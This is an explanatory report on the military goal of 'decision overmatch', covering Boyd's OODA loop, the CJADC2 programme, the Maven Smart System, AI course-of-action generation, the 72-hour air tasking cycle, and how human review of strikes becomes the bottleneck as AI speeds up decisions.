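# Decision Overmatch and the Race Between Militaries to Decide Faster

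## What does decision overmatch mean, and where does the goal come from?

Decision overmatch is the military goal of sensing, deciding and acting so much faster and better than an enemy that the enemy cannot keep up. Armed forces in several countries now pursue it, the US military above all. They look to artificial intelligence to achieve it because software can sort data from satellites, drones and radars far faster than staff officers can. The idea goes back to a fighter pilot's explanation of air combat over Korea. It later appeared in American plans of the 1990s for a networked force, and then in the present programme to link every sensor and commander in the US military.

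The phrase "decision overmatch" is rare in official texts. American officers prefer "decision advantage", "decision dominance" or "decision superiority", and they often use one of these in the same sentence as "overmatch". "Decision overmatch" combines the two ideas into a short name for the goal these officers describe.

### Overmatch and decision advantage

The U.S. Army (2014), in the glossary of a document on how it expected to fight future wars, defined overmatch as the use of capabilities or unusual tactics to keep opposing forces from using the equipment and tactics they have or plan to have. Under this definition, having more tanks than an opponent is not enough; an army must keep the opponent from using its own tanks effectively. Taken literally, the definition makes overmatch something an army does, but generals mostly treat it as an advantage that an army has and can lose. General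 James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, wrote in *Army Multi-Domain Transformation* (2021), "Although our Army still maintains overmatch, it is fleeting." The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also refers to maintaining overmatch.

Decision advantage is harder to define. Brian Price, who teaches at the US Air Force's staff college, complained in *Decision Advantage and Initiative* (2024) that the term had "stubbornly eluded" a Defense Department definition for some years, even though the department was building a large programme around it. The Air Force published a definition in November 2021. It was roughly what a force gets from understanding the situation, exchanging information securely, and making and communicating decisions while it keeps an advantage in every domain, meaning land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Price doubted that anyone could keep an advantage in every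 domain. The Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave more of a description than a definition in its June 2022 manual on joint operations. It described leaders deciding quickly enough "to outpace adversaries", helped by a shared intelligence picture, automation and responses planned in advance. In plain words, decision advantage means making better decisions, and acting on them sooner, than an opponent.

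Price adds that a decision gives no advantage until someone acts on it, a condition the official wording leaves out. The benefit comes from the initiative, because the opponent has to drop its own plan and respond.

The clearest official link between the two terms dates from March 2021, when McConville told a conference that speed, range and "convergence" (the Army's word for connecting its systems on a shared network) produce decision dominance, and that "decision dominance gives us the overmatch we need." He did not explain further. The next day General John Murray, who ran the command in charge of modernising the Army, offered what he called a developing definition. Sydney Freedberg reported in Breaking Defense that Murray defined decision dominance as a commander's ability to "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary." The Army then began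 to use the two terms together regularly. In the foreword to *FM 3-0*, its main operations manual, the U.S. Army promises "future decision dominance and overmatch".

Suppose an enemy rocket battery needs ten minutes after firing to pack up and drive off. If its opponent takes thirty minutes to spot the launch, choose a weapon and hit the site, the battery escapes every time. It still escapes if the opponent takes fifteen minutes. If the opponent takes five, the battery is destroyed whenever it fires, so a crew with undamaged launchers and plenty of rockets can't fire without losing them. A speed advantage becomes overmatch only when the opponent can strike before the battery leaves, which explains why officers talk about dominance rather than being somewhat quicker.

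The terms differ in how much they claim, though. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argued that planners chose "advantage" because it sounded marginal and temporary, an edge that both sides keep fighting over, while "superiority" and "dominance" suggest something decisive or lasting. Decision overmatch belongs with the second pair. It is a much larger claim than decision advantage, so evidence of an advantage does not establish overmatch.

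### Command and control, kill chains and decision support

Soldiers discussing decision overmatch often refer to command and control, the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to direct their forces. Command is making decisions and giving orders, and control is the means of passing on those orders and monitoring the results.

A kill chain is the sequence of steps for striking a target. American targeting doctrine divides it into six: find something that may be a target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and get approval, engage, and assess the damage. Because the time adds up across the steps, a missile that flies twice as fast saves little if most of a half-hour chain is spent working out what the radar return is and who may authorise the shot. The search for speed therefore moved from weapons to staff work.

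A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data and offers commanders information or options, while a person formally decides. Demand for these systems is strongest at what soldiers call the operational level, the planning of whole campaigns. Commanders at this level must integrate a great deal of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions, according to *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025). The ambition predates today's AI systems. In its 2014 document, the Army already expected "decision aids" to lighten the mental load on leaders and help them decide rapidly.

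A critic writing in War on the Rocks argued that the Pentagon had reduced decision advantage to shortening the kill chain, and that its main projects modernise control but leave command, the harder part, largely unchanged.

### Boyd's loop

Murray's list of verbs comes from a model by John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who helped shape the F-15 and F-16. Boyd retired as a colonel in 1975 and spent the next two decades giving long slide briefings. According to Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), the full set has 327 slides and takes 15 hours to present.

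Boyd began by asking why American F-86 pilots won most of their duels in the Korean War against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which could climb and turn better. He concluded that F-86 pilots could see more through the canopy and, thanks to powered controls, switch manoeuvres more quickly. After a few switches, the MiG pilot was responding to a move that was already over. Boyd found the same pattern in Israel's hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976 and in the German defeat of France in 1940. Slightly East of New (2010), a website on Boyd's ideas, reproduces a slide with the message "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

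The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) came from this. A fighter takes in the situation, works out what it means, picks a response and carries it out. The response changes the situation, and the loop begins again. Getting inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation before the opponent has finished responding to the last version of it. Say one side needs four minutes for a full cycle and the other needs ten. When the slower side first acts, its picture is ten minutes old, and the faster side has already changed the facts twice. The slower side's move therefore misses, and its commander has to make sense of that failure as well as the new situation. Boyd expected these errors to compound until they ended in paralysis. His 1987 briefing on command and control lists the symptoms he wanted to produce in an enemy, including doubt, mistrust, confusion and panic.

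Orientation mattered most to Boyd. He called it the *schwerpunkt*, the German military term for the point where the main effort falls, and described it as the "images, views, or impressions of the world" that heritage, culture, past experience and unfolding events produce in a person. Two commanders can interpret the same radar screen differently if one expects an attack and the other a bluff. Orientation also steers the next round of observation, since people look for what they already suspect is there. A side that orients badly can go round the loop quickly and still be wrong each time.

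The popular version of the model, in which whoever cycles fastest wins, is thus narrower than Boyd's, and several of his readers object to the way armed forces use it. Chuck Spinney, a close associate, wrote in Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* that Boyd came to care about quickness in the interplay between opposing loops, and that a focus on absolute speed can mislead. Boyd is partly responsible for the confusion. According to Slightly East of New's *Influence strategies*, the phrase "OODA loop" appears by itself on only five of the 319 slides he made before his last work, and he didn't define it on any of them. He nearly always wrote of operating *inside* someone else's loops. He wrote down a definition only in a short final briefing, which he finished revising in January 1996, a year before he died.

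Boyd also scorned technical fixes. He complained that the institutional response to the chaotic evacuation of Saigon in 1975 and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 was to ask for more sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into "one giant fully informed, fully capable C&C [command and control] system". He wanted people to share enough understanding and trust to act without waiting for instructions. Price sees a resemblance between the system Boyd mocked and the one the Pentagon is now building in his name, but he also thinks Boyd overcorrected, because few American commanders since Vietnam would willingly go to war without their airborne radar planes.

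Still, the vocabulary spread. Boyd helped persuade the US Marine Corps to adopt manoeuvre warfare, which aims to break up an enemy's cohesion rather than wear down its numbers, and he visited Defense Secretary Dick Cheney fairly often before the 1991 Gulf War. Hammond recounts that when the war ended in a rapid victory, generals and television presenters explained it as "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle".

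### From information superiority to CJADC2

American planners also drew a lesson about information from the Gulf War. *Joint Vision 2010*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1996 template for the future force, centred on "information superiority", the ability to collect, process and distribute an uninterrupted flow of information while denying an enemy the same. Two years later Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical officer on the Joint Staff, gave the approach its best-known name, network-centric warfare. They argued that combat power comes less from individual ships or aircraft than from the links between them. A linked force can share one picture of the battle, its junior units can coordinate without waiting for orders from above, and its commanders can act early enough to close off an enemy's options.

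The next edition, *Joint Vision 2020*, was published in 2000 and treated information as worth having only if it led to "decision superiority". It described this as better decisions, reached and carried out faster than an opponent can react. That description, written two decades before Murray's definition, contains almost every element of today's goal.

The Army pursued the idea in the 2000s with Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles and sensors that would let commanders "see first, understand first, act first, and finish decisively." The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. Freedberg asked Murray whether decision dominance didn't sound a lot like that program. Murray answered that he had pulled the records of the failure, and that a major cause was fixing requirements before anyone understood the technologies or how hard it would be to integrate them. This time the Army would experiment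 first, in trials called Project Convergence. McConville credited the trials with engaging targets in "tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes".

The current programme is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Combined" refers to allies, and earlier texts call the programme JADC2. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) describes it as the Defense Department's concept for connecting the sensors of all the military services. Traditionally each service built its own networks, so an Air Force radar could not simply pass a target to an Army launcher. Each service now contributes a project, such as the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System or the Navy's Project Overmatch.

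The fullest public account is the Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), which divides the work into three steps. To "sense" is to collect data from every domain and share it. To "make sense" is to use the data to understand what the enemy is doing and will do next, and AI and machine learning are expected to speed up the commander's decision cycle at this step. To "act" is to make the decision and send it out. The stated aim is to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". The word "inside" echoes Boyd, though the strategy includes his separate step of deciding in "act". General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also emphasised speed when he explained the strategy's purpose to the public, and C4ISRNET (2022) reported that he spoke of dramatically speeding up information sharing and decision making.

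The drafters want "pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permissions that senior leaders grant in advance and that take effect when a specified event occurs. These permissions save time because leaders make the decision before the facts are known. The drafters also plan for the network to fail, and want subordinate commanders to know their superior's intent well enough to carry on when communications break. One of their five lines of work is to integrate the programme, where appropriate, with the command and control of nuclear weapons.

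The goal has outlasted changes of government and of chiefs. Military Times reported that by July 2026 the Pentagon was putting billions of dollars into AI, networks and autonomous systems under CJADC2. Lieutenant General Joe Ryan, the Army's operations chief, has called decision dominance "the most important line of effort we're pursuing", according to *Army Seeks ‘Decision Dominance’ Over Fast-Moving Enemy* from AUSA, the Army's professional association.

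### Speed, quality, volume and disruption

Officers who speak of decision dominance usually run together four things that a force can have separately.

Speed is the time from seeing something to acting on it. Because it is the easiest part of decision overmatch to measure, people tend to use it as a proxy for the rest, as McConville did when he spoke of seconds and minutes. Murray distinguished the physical speed of a hypersonic missile from the cognitive speed of a commander who has just received options from an AI.

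Quality is whether the decision is right, or at least better than the enemy's. More information can help, as can experience or knowing something the enemy does not. Intelligence writers quoted by Price define decision advantage almost entirely by quality. They hold that the better-informed leader has the advantage, regardless of who decides first. Speed and quality can conflict, because an officer who skips the second look at a drone image decides faster but sometimes hits the wrong building.

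The number of decisions a headquarters can handle at once is separate from how fast it makes each one. A targeting cell that needs twenty minutes per target and works on ten in parallel gets through thirty an hour. It can reach sixty by halving the time or by working on twenty in parallel. Both methods work against a long list of fixed targets, but only halving the time helps against a launcher that is about to drive away. Handling more targets at once is still useful, because an enemy who must answer many threats at once may fail even if each one develops slowly. In its 2014 document, the Army called this presenting "multiple dilemmas". Seven years later, McConville's staff warned that China and Russia meant to do the same to American forces, with sustained pressure that "takes away friendly decision space".

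A force can also gain a relative advantage without improving its own decisions, by making the enemy's slower or worse. It can do this by jamming the enemy's radios, hacking its networks, feeding it false signals or killing its commanders. *More than Half the Battle* (Dougherty 2021), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats this kind of disruption as half of the contest, based partly on more than ten wargames set around 2030. In those games, the side that could throw its opponent into chaos while keeping enough order to command its own forces gained an enormous advantage. In nearly every scenario where the American team used current concepts, that side was the Chinese or Russian one. Wargames show what experienced players think is plausible but cannot prove what would happen. Dougherty concluded that the Pentagon should stop seeking information "overmatch"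 and learn to fight well enough with damaged systems.

AI affects speed, volume, judgment and disruption to different degrees. Software that recognises vehicles in images clearly adds speed and volume. Whether it improves judgment depends on the task and the people using it, and disruption may not require AI.

### Strategic stability

Disruption also matters beyond the battlefield when the enemy has nuclear weapons, because it can affect strategic stability, a condition in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. The idea comes from the nuclear strategists of the 1950s. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1959 that a country's nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them, and of the command system that would launch them, can survive a surprise attack and hit back. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. A year later,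 the economist Thomas Schelling showed that if each side suspects the other may strike first to avoid being struck, each has a reason to go first, even when both would rather have peace. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, extends this idea beyond nuclear war. Two or more countries are in a stable relation when they perceive a balance of power in which nobody needs to start or escalate a war "unless it is deliberate". This definition allows for a war that a government chooses because it believes its core interests are at stake, but not one that begins because a leader was afraid to wait.

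## How does AI shorten a military decision?

Most of the time in a military decision goes into handling information. Staff officers collect reports from systems that can't exchange data, copy them onto a map, find out which units are free, and type the order into yet another system. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that before software like Maven existed, his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The estimate, cited in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, is rough and comes from the programme's founder, but it does show which part of the work the engineers tried to shorten.

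*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI decision support system by six functions. The system gathers many kinds of data into one store, produces information suited to each user's job, and lets users build their own displays. It also automates steps that follow a decision, shares its store with other authorised people, and connects directly to the older systems that control weapons and supplies. The study's main example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military.

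### How Maven grew

Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up Project Maven in 2017 to deal with a glut of video. Analysts at the time often watched drone footage for sixteen hours a day, as Stanley (2026) recalls in *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to Congress as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The engineers thought software could scan the footage and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

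The idea worked, but it saved less time than the engineers had hoped. An analyst who received an alert still had to move it through PowerPoint slides and eight unconnected screens before anyone could act on it. The team therefore sent engineers to sit with military users and rebuild the whole process. Its main partner became the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps first tested the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well.

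Probasco (2024) based *Building the Tech Coalition* on interviews and a visit to one of the corps's development exercises. Developers delivered new versions every 90 days, timed to military exercises that quickly exposed whatever didn't work. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. By her account, the corps eventually needed about twenty people to match a targeting cell that had employed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war.

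Maven then spread quickly. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every unit, including reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). But having an account means only that someone can log in. When reporters asked in August whether all the regional and specialist commands had the latest tools, a Pentagon official did not answer directly, according to *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

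### From sensor to order

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher under some trees. A radar track, an intercepted radio message and last week's report on the same wood may all concern that launcher, but they are stored in different systems and formats. Before Maven, analysts sometimes compared paper printouts from terminals in different places. Maven first takes in data from these systems and connects the entries that seem to belong together. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

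The next step is detection. A computer-vision model, which is software trained on labelled pictures to recognise kinds of object, searches the video and draws a yellow box around the launcher. The model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and one trained on European winter scenes may miss a tank in a desert, so an analyst has to confirm or reject the label. In March 2026, Stanley publicly demonstrated this step with three mouse clicks, which turned the object on the screen into a "detection" and moved it into a queue of work (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

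The launcher now appears on a map together with friendly units and whatever else the user selects. The system shows an artillery officer the likely threats and the units best placed to engage them, and a supply officer which units will soon run short of shells. Users can also build their own displays and small applications. The Marines, for example, replaced their manual procedure for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

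The software then lists the aircraft, drones and batteries nearby and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Suppose a drone could hit the launcher in four minutes but would then have to return to base, while a battery would need seven minutes and has shells to spare. Ranking by time alone puts the drone first, but giving weight to keeping a drone overhead may put the battery first. Whoever chose the weights has therefore made part of the decision before the officer sees the list.

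After an authorized officer approves the strike, the system automates what follows. The Army's version of Maven connects directly to the software that controls artillery, so the target's coordinates and the order to fire go to the battery without anyone retyping them. After the strike, users check the damage through the same feeds. Maven also filters what each person can see by role and clearance, which allowed NATO members to take part in one of the corps's exercises in 2023.

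Better image recognition shortens only one step in this sequence. Much of the time saved comes from the gaps between steps, where a person used to copy information, make phone calls, wait, or reconcile two versions of the same list.

### What language models and agents add

A vision model produces labels such as "truck, here, 14:05", but it can't process a captured order or explain why the trucks matter. Large language models, which learn from text and code, can also process reports, plans and messages, and analysts can question them in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that they can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. An analyst could ask which depots have become busier since Tuesday and receive a paragraph with the sightings behind it. Previously, somebody had to translate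 the question into searches and write up the results.

Until recently, Anthropic's Claude was the main language model in Maven. According to BBC sources cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, Claude and other models used data from satellite images and drone footage to help identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using its products. The move took longer than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a fast-tracked migration in September, and the Pentagon confirmed only in October that it had finished. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former Pentagon official, concluded that such models are hard to remove once they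 are built into a system. A headquarters that relies on one to decide faster therefore also depends on the company that supplies it.

AI agents shorten decisions further because they don't wait for somebody to ask. An assistant responds to a question, whereas an agent carries out a task of several steps with little prompting. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* stresses that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. Even so, an agent that offers a commander three options has already filtered the developments behind them, and the commander can't easily review what it left out.

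The doubts about agents concern reliability and oversight. In *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Washington Technology, 2026), a Defense Department security official says that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The number of agents supports this concern. By May, the department's general AI platform alone had produced more than 60,000, most of them presumably for office work. The same article cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word it produces and so must fail on problems that need more. This objection is weaker for agents because they can hand a heavy calculation to an ordinary program, such as a route planner, and use the result.

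Testing is a more practical difficulty. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) raises concerns about early demonstrations in which a single assistant identified enemy units, looked up facts, drafted plans and sent commands to a drone. Testers can establish how well a tool does one defined job, but they can't test an open-ended list of jobs, and users of a conversational assistant are tempted to give it jobs that weren't tested.

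### Drafting and comparing plans

Soldiers call a possible plan a course of action. For the launcher, it might be just a choice of weapon. For a brigade or a whole campaign, it sets out which units go where, in what order, and with what support. A staff can take many hours to work out several of these for a commander to choose from.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a way to automate the work. The three researchers come from South Korea's defence ministry, Inha University and the country's Agency for Defense Development. Their design follows the steps a human staff takes:

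1. In mission analysis, a language model interprets the higher headquarters' plan and extracts the unit's task and limits. Other models combine several kinds of data about the ground and the enemy, and estimate what the enemy is likely to do.
2. In development, the system drafts plans that fit the task, the terrain and the forces available.
3. In analysis, it plays those plans against the enemy's likely moves in a simulated wargame, with different models for different levels of command.
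4. In the decision, the commander chooses.

A battalion might have to cross a river by dawn at one of two bridges. The system drafts three plans: cross in the north, cross in the south, or feint north and cross south. The enemy might defend the north, defend the south, or hold its forces back. Software can simulate all nine combinations of plan and response, and repeat each with different weather or losses. A staff short of time may play through only one or two by hand.

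Park and colleagues want to combine older and newer methods because each has a weakness. Systems built on written rules can show why they recommend a plan, but they cover only the situations their designers foresaw. A neural network that goes straight from raw data to a recommendation is fast and handles more varied situations, but it gives an officer no reasons to check. Their paper proposes a design, so it supports the claim that engineers know which parts to assemble but gives little evidence of how good the plans would be.

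The method depends on the guess about the enemy in the first step. If the enemy does something that the system left off its list, all nine battles assume the wrong enemy plan, and the best-scoring plan may be a bad one. Park and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates of the enemy's plan lead to poor decisions. More computing doesn't solve this problem. Probasco, Burtell and their co-authors compare it to predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, and they cite research that found that few models of combat, apart from those based on physics, had ever passed adequate validation.

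Reported speeds can also leave out preparation time. When an AI system drafted courses of action in under a minute at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, the vendor had already standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form the software could use (Richards and Arrington, *The Machine Staff*, 2026).

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The same obstacle affects, on a much larger scale, how the United States plans air strikes. For each day of a campaign, an air headquarters issues an air tasking order that assigns every aircraft its mission, target, timing, call sign, radio frequency and refuelling point. Planning for each order starts 72 hours before the day it covers begins. The schedule dates from the Vietnam War, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found it essentially unchanged in a 2024 Air Force manual.

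It takes that long because each choice depends on others. Planners pick a weapon for each of several hundred targets, then an aircraft that can carry the weapon and survive the air defences on the way. The aircraft needs a qualified crew, often an escort and jamming support, and a tanker at the right place and time. If there aren't enough tankers, the planners change earlier choices. The stages overlap, as the table shows.

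| Hours before the day begins | Work | Product | What software could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72–60 | Turn the commander's guidance into directions | Air operations directive | Little, since this is mostly strategic judgment |
| 60–36 | Develop, nominate and rank targets | Prioritised target list | Keeping one current list in place of many spreadsheets and slides |
| 48–18 | Match weapons, aircraft and crews to targets, then schedule them | Master air attack plan | Gathering availability data and calculating the schedule |
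| 18–12 | Write the detailed orders | Air tasking order and its supporting documents | Drafting and formatting, and preparing versions for allies |

Squadrons then have the last twelve hours to get crews and aircraft ready.

The target list closes 36 hours ahead. A small reserve of aircraft can deal with surprises, but not with a commander who suddenly wants several dozen listed targets hit tomorrow instead of next week. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two CSET researchers repeatedly saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks, the commander. Late changes are hard because they disrupt other flights. Moving one strike flight earlier may take the tanker that three others were counting on, and each of those then needs a new time or tanker.

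Scheduling of this kind suits computers. Delivery companies such as FedEx and Amazon assign parcels to vehicles and revise the routes as urgent orders arrive, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that assigning bombs and bases to targets is the same mathematical problem. They expect the time needed to allocate aircraft to fall from 12 to 18 hours to a few, including human review, and writing orders to become almost a push-button task. They would leave the detailed planning of each attack to experienced aircrew. A single shared list would also help with safety, because an officer with an outdated copy may not know that a target has moved to the no-strike list. Delivery companies don't have to plan for enemy fire, which limits the comparison, but it is still a fair argument that the calculations no longer require three days.

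The software can't currently get some of the facts it needs. Suppose striking a target requires four long-range cruise missiles of a particular type. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots are free. The software still can't assign the mission, because the record of whether those pilots have qualified on that missile is in the squadron's own files. Someone has to ask the squadron, which delays a schedule that takes only minutes to calculate.

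The military keeps a great deal of information, such as which aircraft are under repair, how many shells a depot has and which trucks have drivers, in local spreadsheets, notebooks and people's heads. Units regard this information as administrative and are often reluctant to release it because they fear that outsiders will misread it or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that these bureaucratic obstacles matter more than the difficulty of writing the software. The Pentagon has been calling for common data standards for about twenty years. It has made progress in sharing intelligence and the locations of its own units, but relatively little in sharing data on ammunition, trucks and crew qualifications. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to open their data to AI, with more pressure from the top than before, but the history gives some reason to doubt that an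 order will be enough.

### Why the pressure falls on human review

Once software gathers the information and does the calculations, human review becomes the slow part. In a 60-minute cycle, for example, machines might assist with 45 minutes of work while people spend the other 15 checking the target's identity, the danger to civilians and whether the strike is lawful and worthwhile. If the machine-assisted work goes ten times faster, it takes 4.5 minutes and the whole cycle takes 19.5. The decision is then only about three times faster, and the same 15 minutes of review take up 77 percent of the cycle, up from 25 percent.

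In general the cycle lasts 45/*s* + 15 minutes, where *s* is the speed-up of the machine-assisted part and the 15 minutes are human review. As *s* grows, the total approaches 15 minutes, so even infinitely fast software could make this cycle only four times as fast. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. Once the machine-assisted work is ten times faster, a further tenfold gain saves about four minutes, while cutting the review in half saves seven and a half. Getting the cycle below 15 minutes requires a shorter review.

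The improvement also increases the volume of targets to review tenfold. Previously, a team working on one target at a time finished the machine-assisted work every 45 minutes, so reviewers who needed 15 minutes per target had time to spare. Now a new target arrives every 4.5 minutes, and the headquarters needs four review teams to keep up, or a single team must cut each review to 4.5 minutes. Army leaders have spoken of making a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to hit or dismiss. If twenty people divided that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

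Extra reviewers can handle more cases, but they shorten a single review only if the checks can run side by side. Commanders who want a faster cycle are therefore drawn towards dropping some checks, approving targets in batches, or granting permission in advance for cases that meet set conditions. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) go further in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. (This Murray is a research intern at the National Defense University, not the general.) They propose that software observe, orient and act within limits set by a human supervisor, who would step in directly only to make the decision. They reject handing over the decision itself, because nobody would then be accountable for the use of force.

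Their safeguard is real, but it depends heavily on a single moment. A supervisor who took no part in orientation, the step Boyd thought mattered most, first sees the case when approval is due, with a finished picture and a recommendation on the screen. Under time pressure, the supervisor is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear a form of this bias in which officers stop comparing sources because they assume the system has already done so. They also expect leaders who see how fast the software works to underestimate the time and people that judgment still needs. Training may not offset this. According to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the Army was developing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators in early 2026, which leaves little time to learn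 when a detection is likely to be wrong.

A headquarters does not have to use all the saved time to act faster. It could add ten minutes to the review, giving its officers 25 instead of 15, and still finish in 29.5 minutes, twice as fast as before. That would be an easy choice for a bunker or a bridge. But the rocket crew that packs up and leaves within ten minutes would escape during even a 15-minute review, however good the software is. Commanders most want speed against mobile targets like these, so the case for a shorter review will sound most convincing there.

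## Does the side that decides faster win?

The rocket crew's ability to drive off within ten minutes is only part of the case for speed. American commanders also expect a faster force to leave its enemy reacting to events that are already over, to hold off a larger army, and to learn more from each week of fighting. Each of these arguments holds under some conditions, depending largely on how much accuracy the force gives up for speed and whether the enemy can get at the information behind its decisions.

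### The case for tempo

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, ranks decision superiority above every other trend in modern war. Paparo (2026), in *Opening Remarks at the 37th International Military Law and Operations Conference*, defined it as getting through Boyd's four steps sooner than an opponent, then assessing the result, learning from it and adjusting faster too. He told his audience of military lawyers that cheap drones are cutting the time for decisions from days and hours to minutes and seconds. This leaves militaries less choice about speed. If a swarm is two minutes from a ship, the crew has to decide within two minutes or take the hit. Paparo still reserved the decision to kill for people, promising that "we will never abdicate the human responsibility to take a life."

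For an attacking force, the argument for speed comes from Boyd. If the force acts faster than the enemy, the enemy's next order will respond to a situation that no longer exists. In April Paparo (2026), in *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, told senators that in a crisis his forces would act faster than any adversary to gain "first mover advantage" while limiting the risk of miscalculation.

Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that the faster side wins. In *Offset-X Evolved*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, they argue that "speed becomes a weapon in itself." In one of their scenarios, an enemy fires anti-ship missiles at an American carrier group and ballistic missiles at a Patriot air-defence battery ashore. Today each unit might handle its own threat while human controllers try to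 coordinate. In the scenario, an AI battle manager ranks the threats, sends fighters already airborne after the launch platforms, passes Air Force radar data to the Patriot crew, and gives commanders one plan to approve or adjust. Cyber units disrupt the enemy's command network at the same time, so the enemy slows down as the Americans speed up. The scenario is invented, so it shows only what advocates expect.

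Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who set up Project Maven, goes further. In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), he predicted that AI-enabled battle networks would make networks without AI obsolete, and cited a Pentagon wargame in which less experienced officers with AI beat veterans without it. The result suggests that software can make up for some lack of experience, but it doesn't show that the officers with AI won because they were faster. Work was advising an AI company at the time. He also sits on the Special Competitive Studies Project's board of advisers, and Lyons and colleagues rely on him for part of their argument, so their views are not independent.

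Speed also lets a military hit some targets it could not hit before. In 1991, coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers with little success. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, discussed that hunt in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall* because the same problem had come up again. The interview was recorded six days into the 2026 American and Israeli air campaign against Iran.

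A faster force may also need fewer guns. Ten batteries that complete a firing cycle in 20 minutes can engage 30 targets an hour, as many as 30 batteries that take an hour each. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues more generally that AI's lethality lies more in the data, decision systems and networks that shape when and whether a force fires than in the weapon itself. Lyons and colleagues credit Delta, Ukraine's digital command system, with giving Ukrainian units an edge in decisions over a larger Russian army. But each of the ten faster batteries in the example uses up its shells three times as fast, so speed can replace guns only while the ammunition lasts. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that "mass matters" and that factories will decide long wars.

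### The fastest learner

The newest argument concerns a longer loop, from one engagement to the next software update. Lyons and colleagues write that the overmatch in today's warfare is "the velocity of adaptation." The US Navy has built a strategy on the same idea, announcing in July 2026 a plan to "out-learn and out-fight any adversary" (*Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026). Hung Cao, the acting secretary, wrote in the strategy's foreword that speed is "the decisive variable in maintaining dominance", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI*.

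The strategy centres on the Navy's "Bits2Effects Cycle". Suppose a destroyer meets a new kind of drone and its radar software mistakes it for a bird. The ship records the radar returns instead of discarding them, then sends them to a place with enough computing power. Software marks how secret the data are and who may see them. Engineers retrain the recognition model, test it, and send the update to the fleet, whose next encounters supply new data. The Navy's main measure is "Mean Time to Effect". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* explains this as the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response or adaptation.

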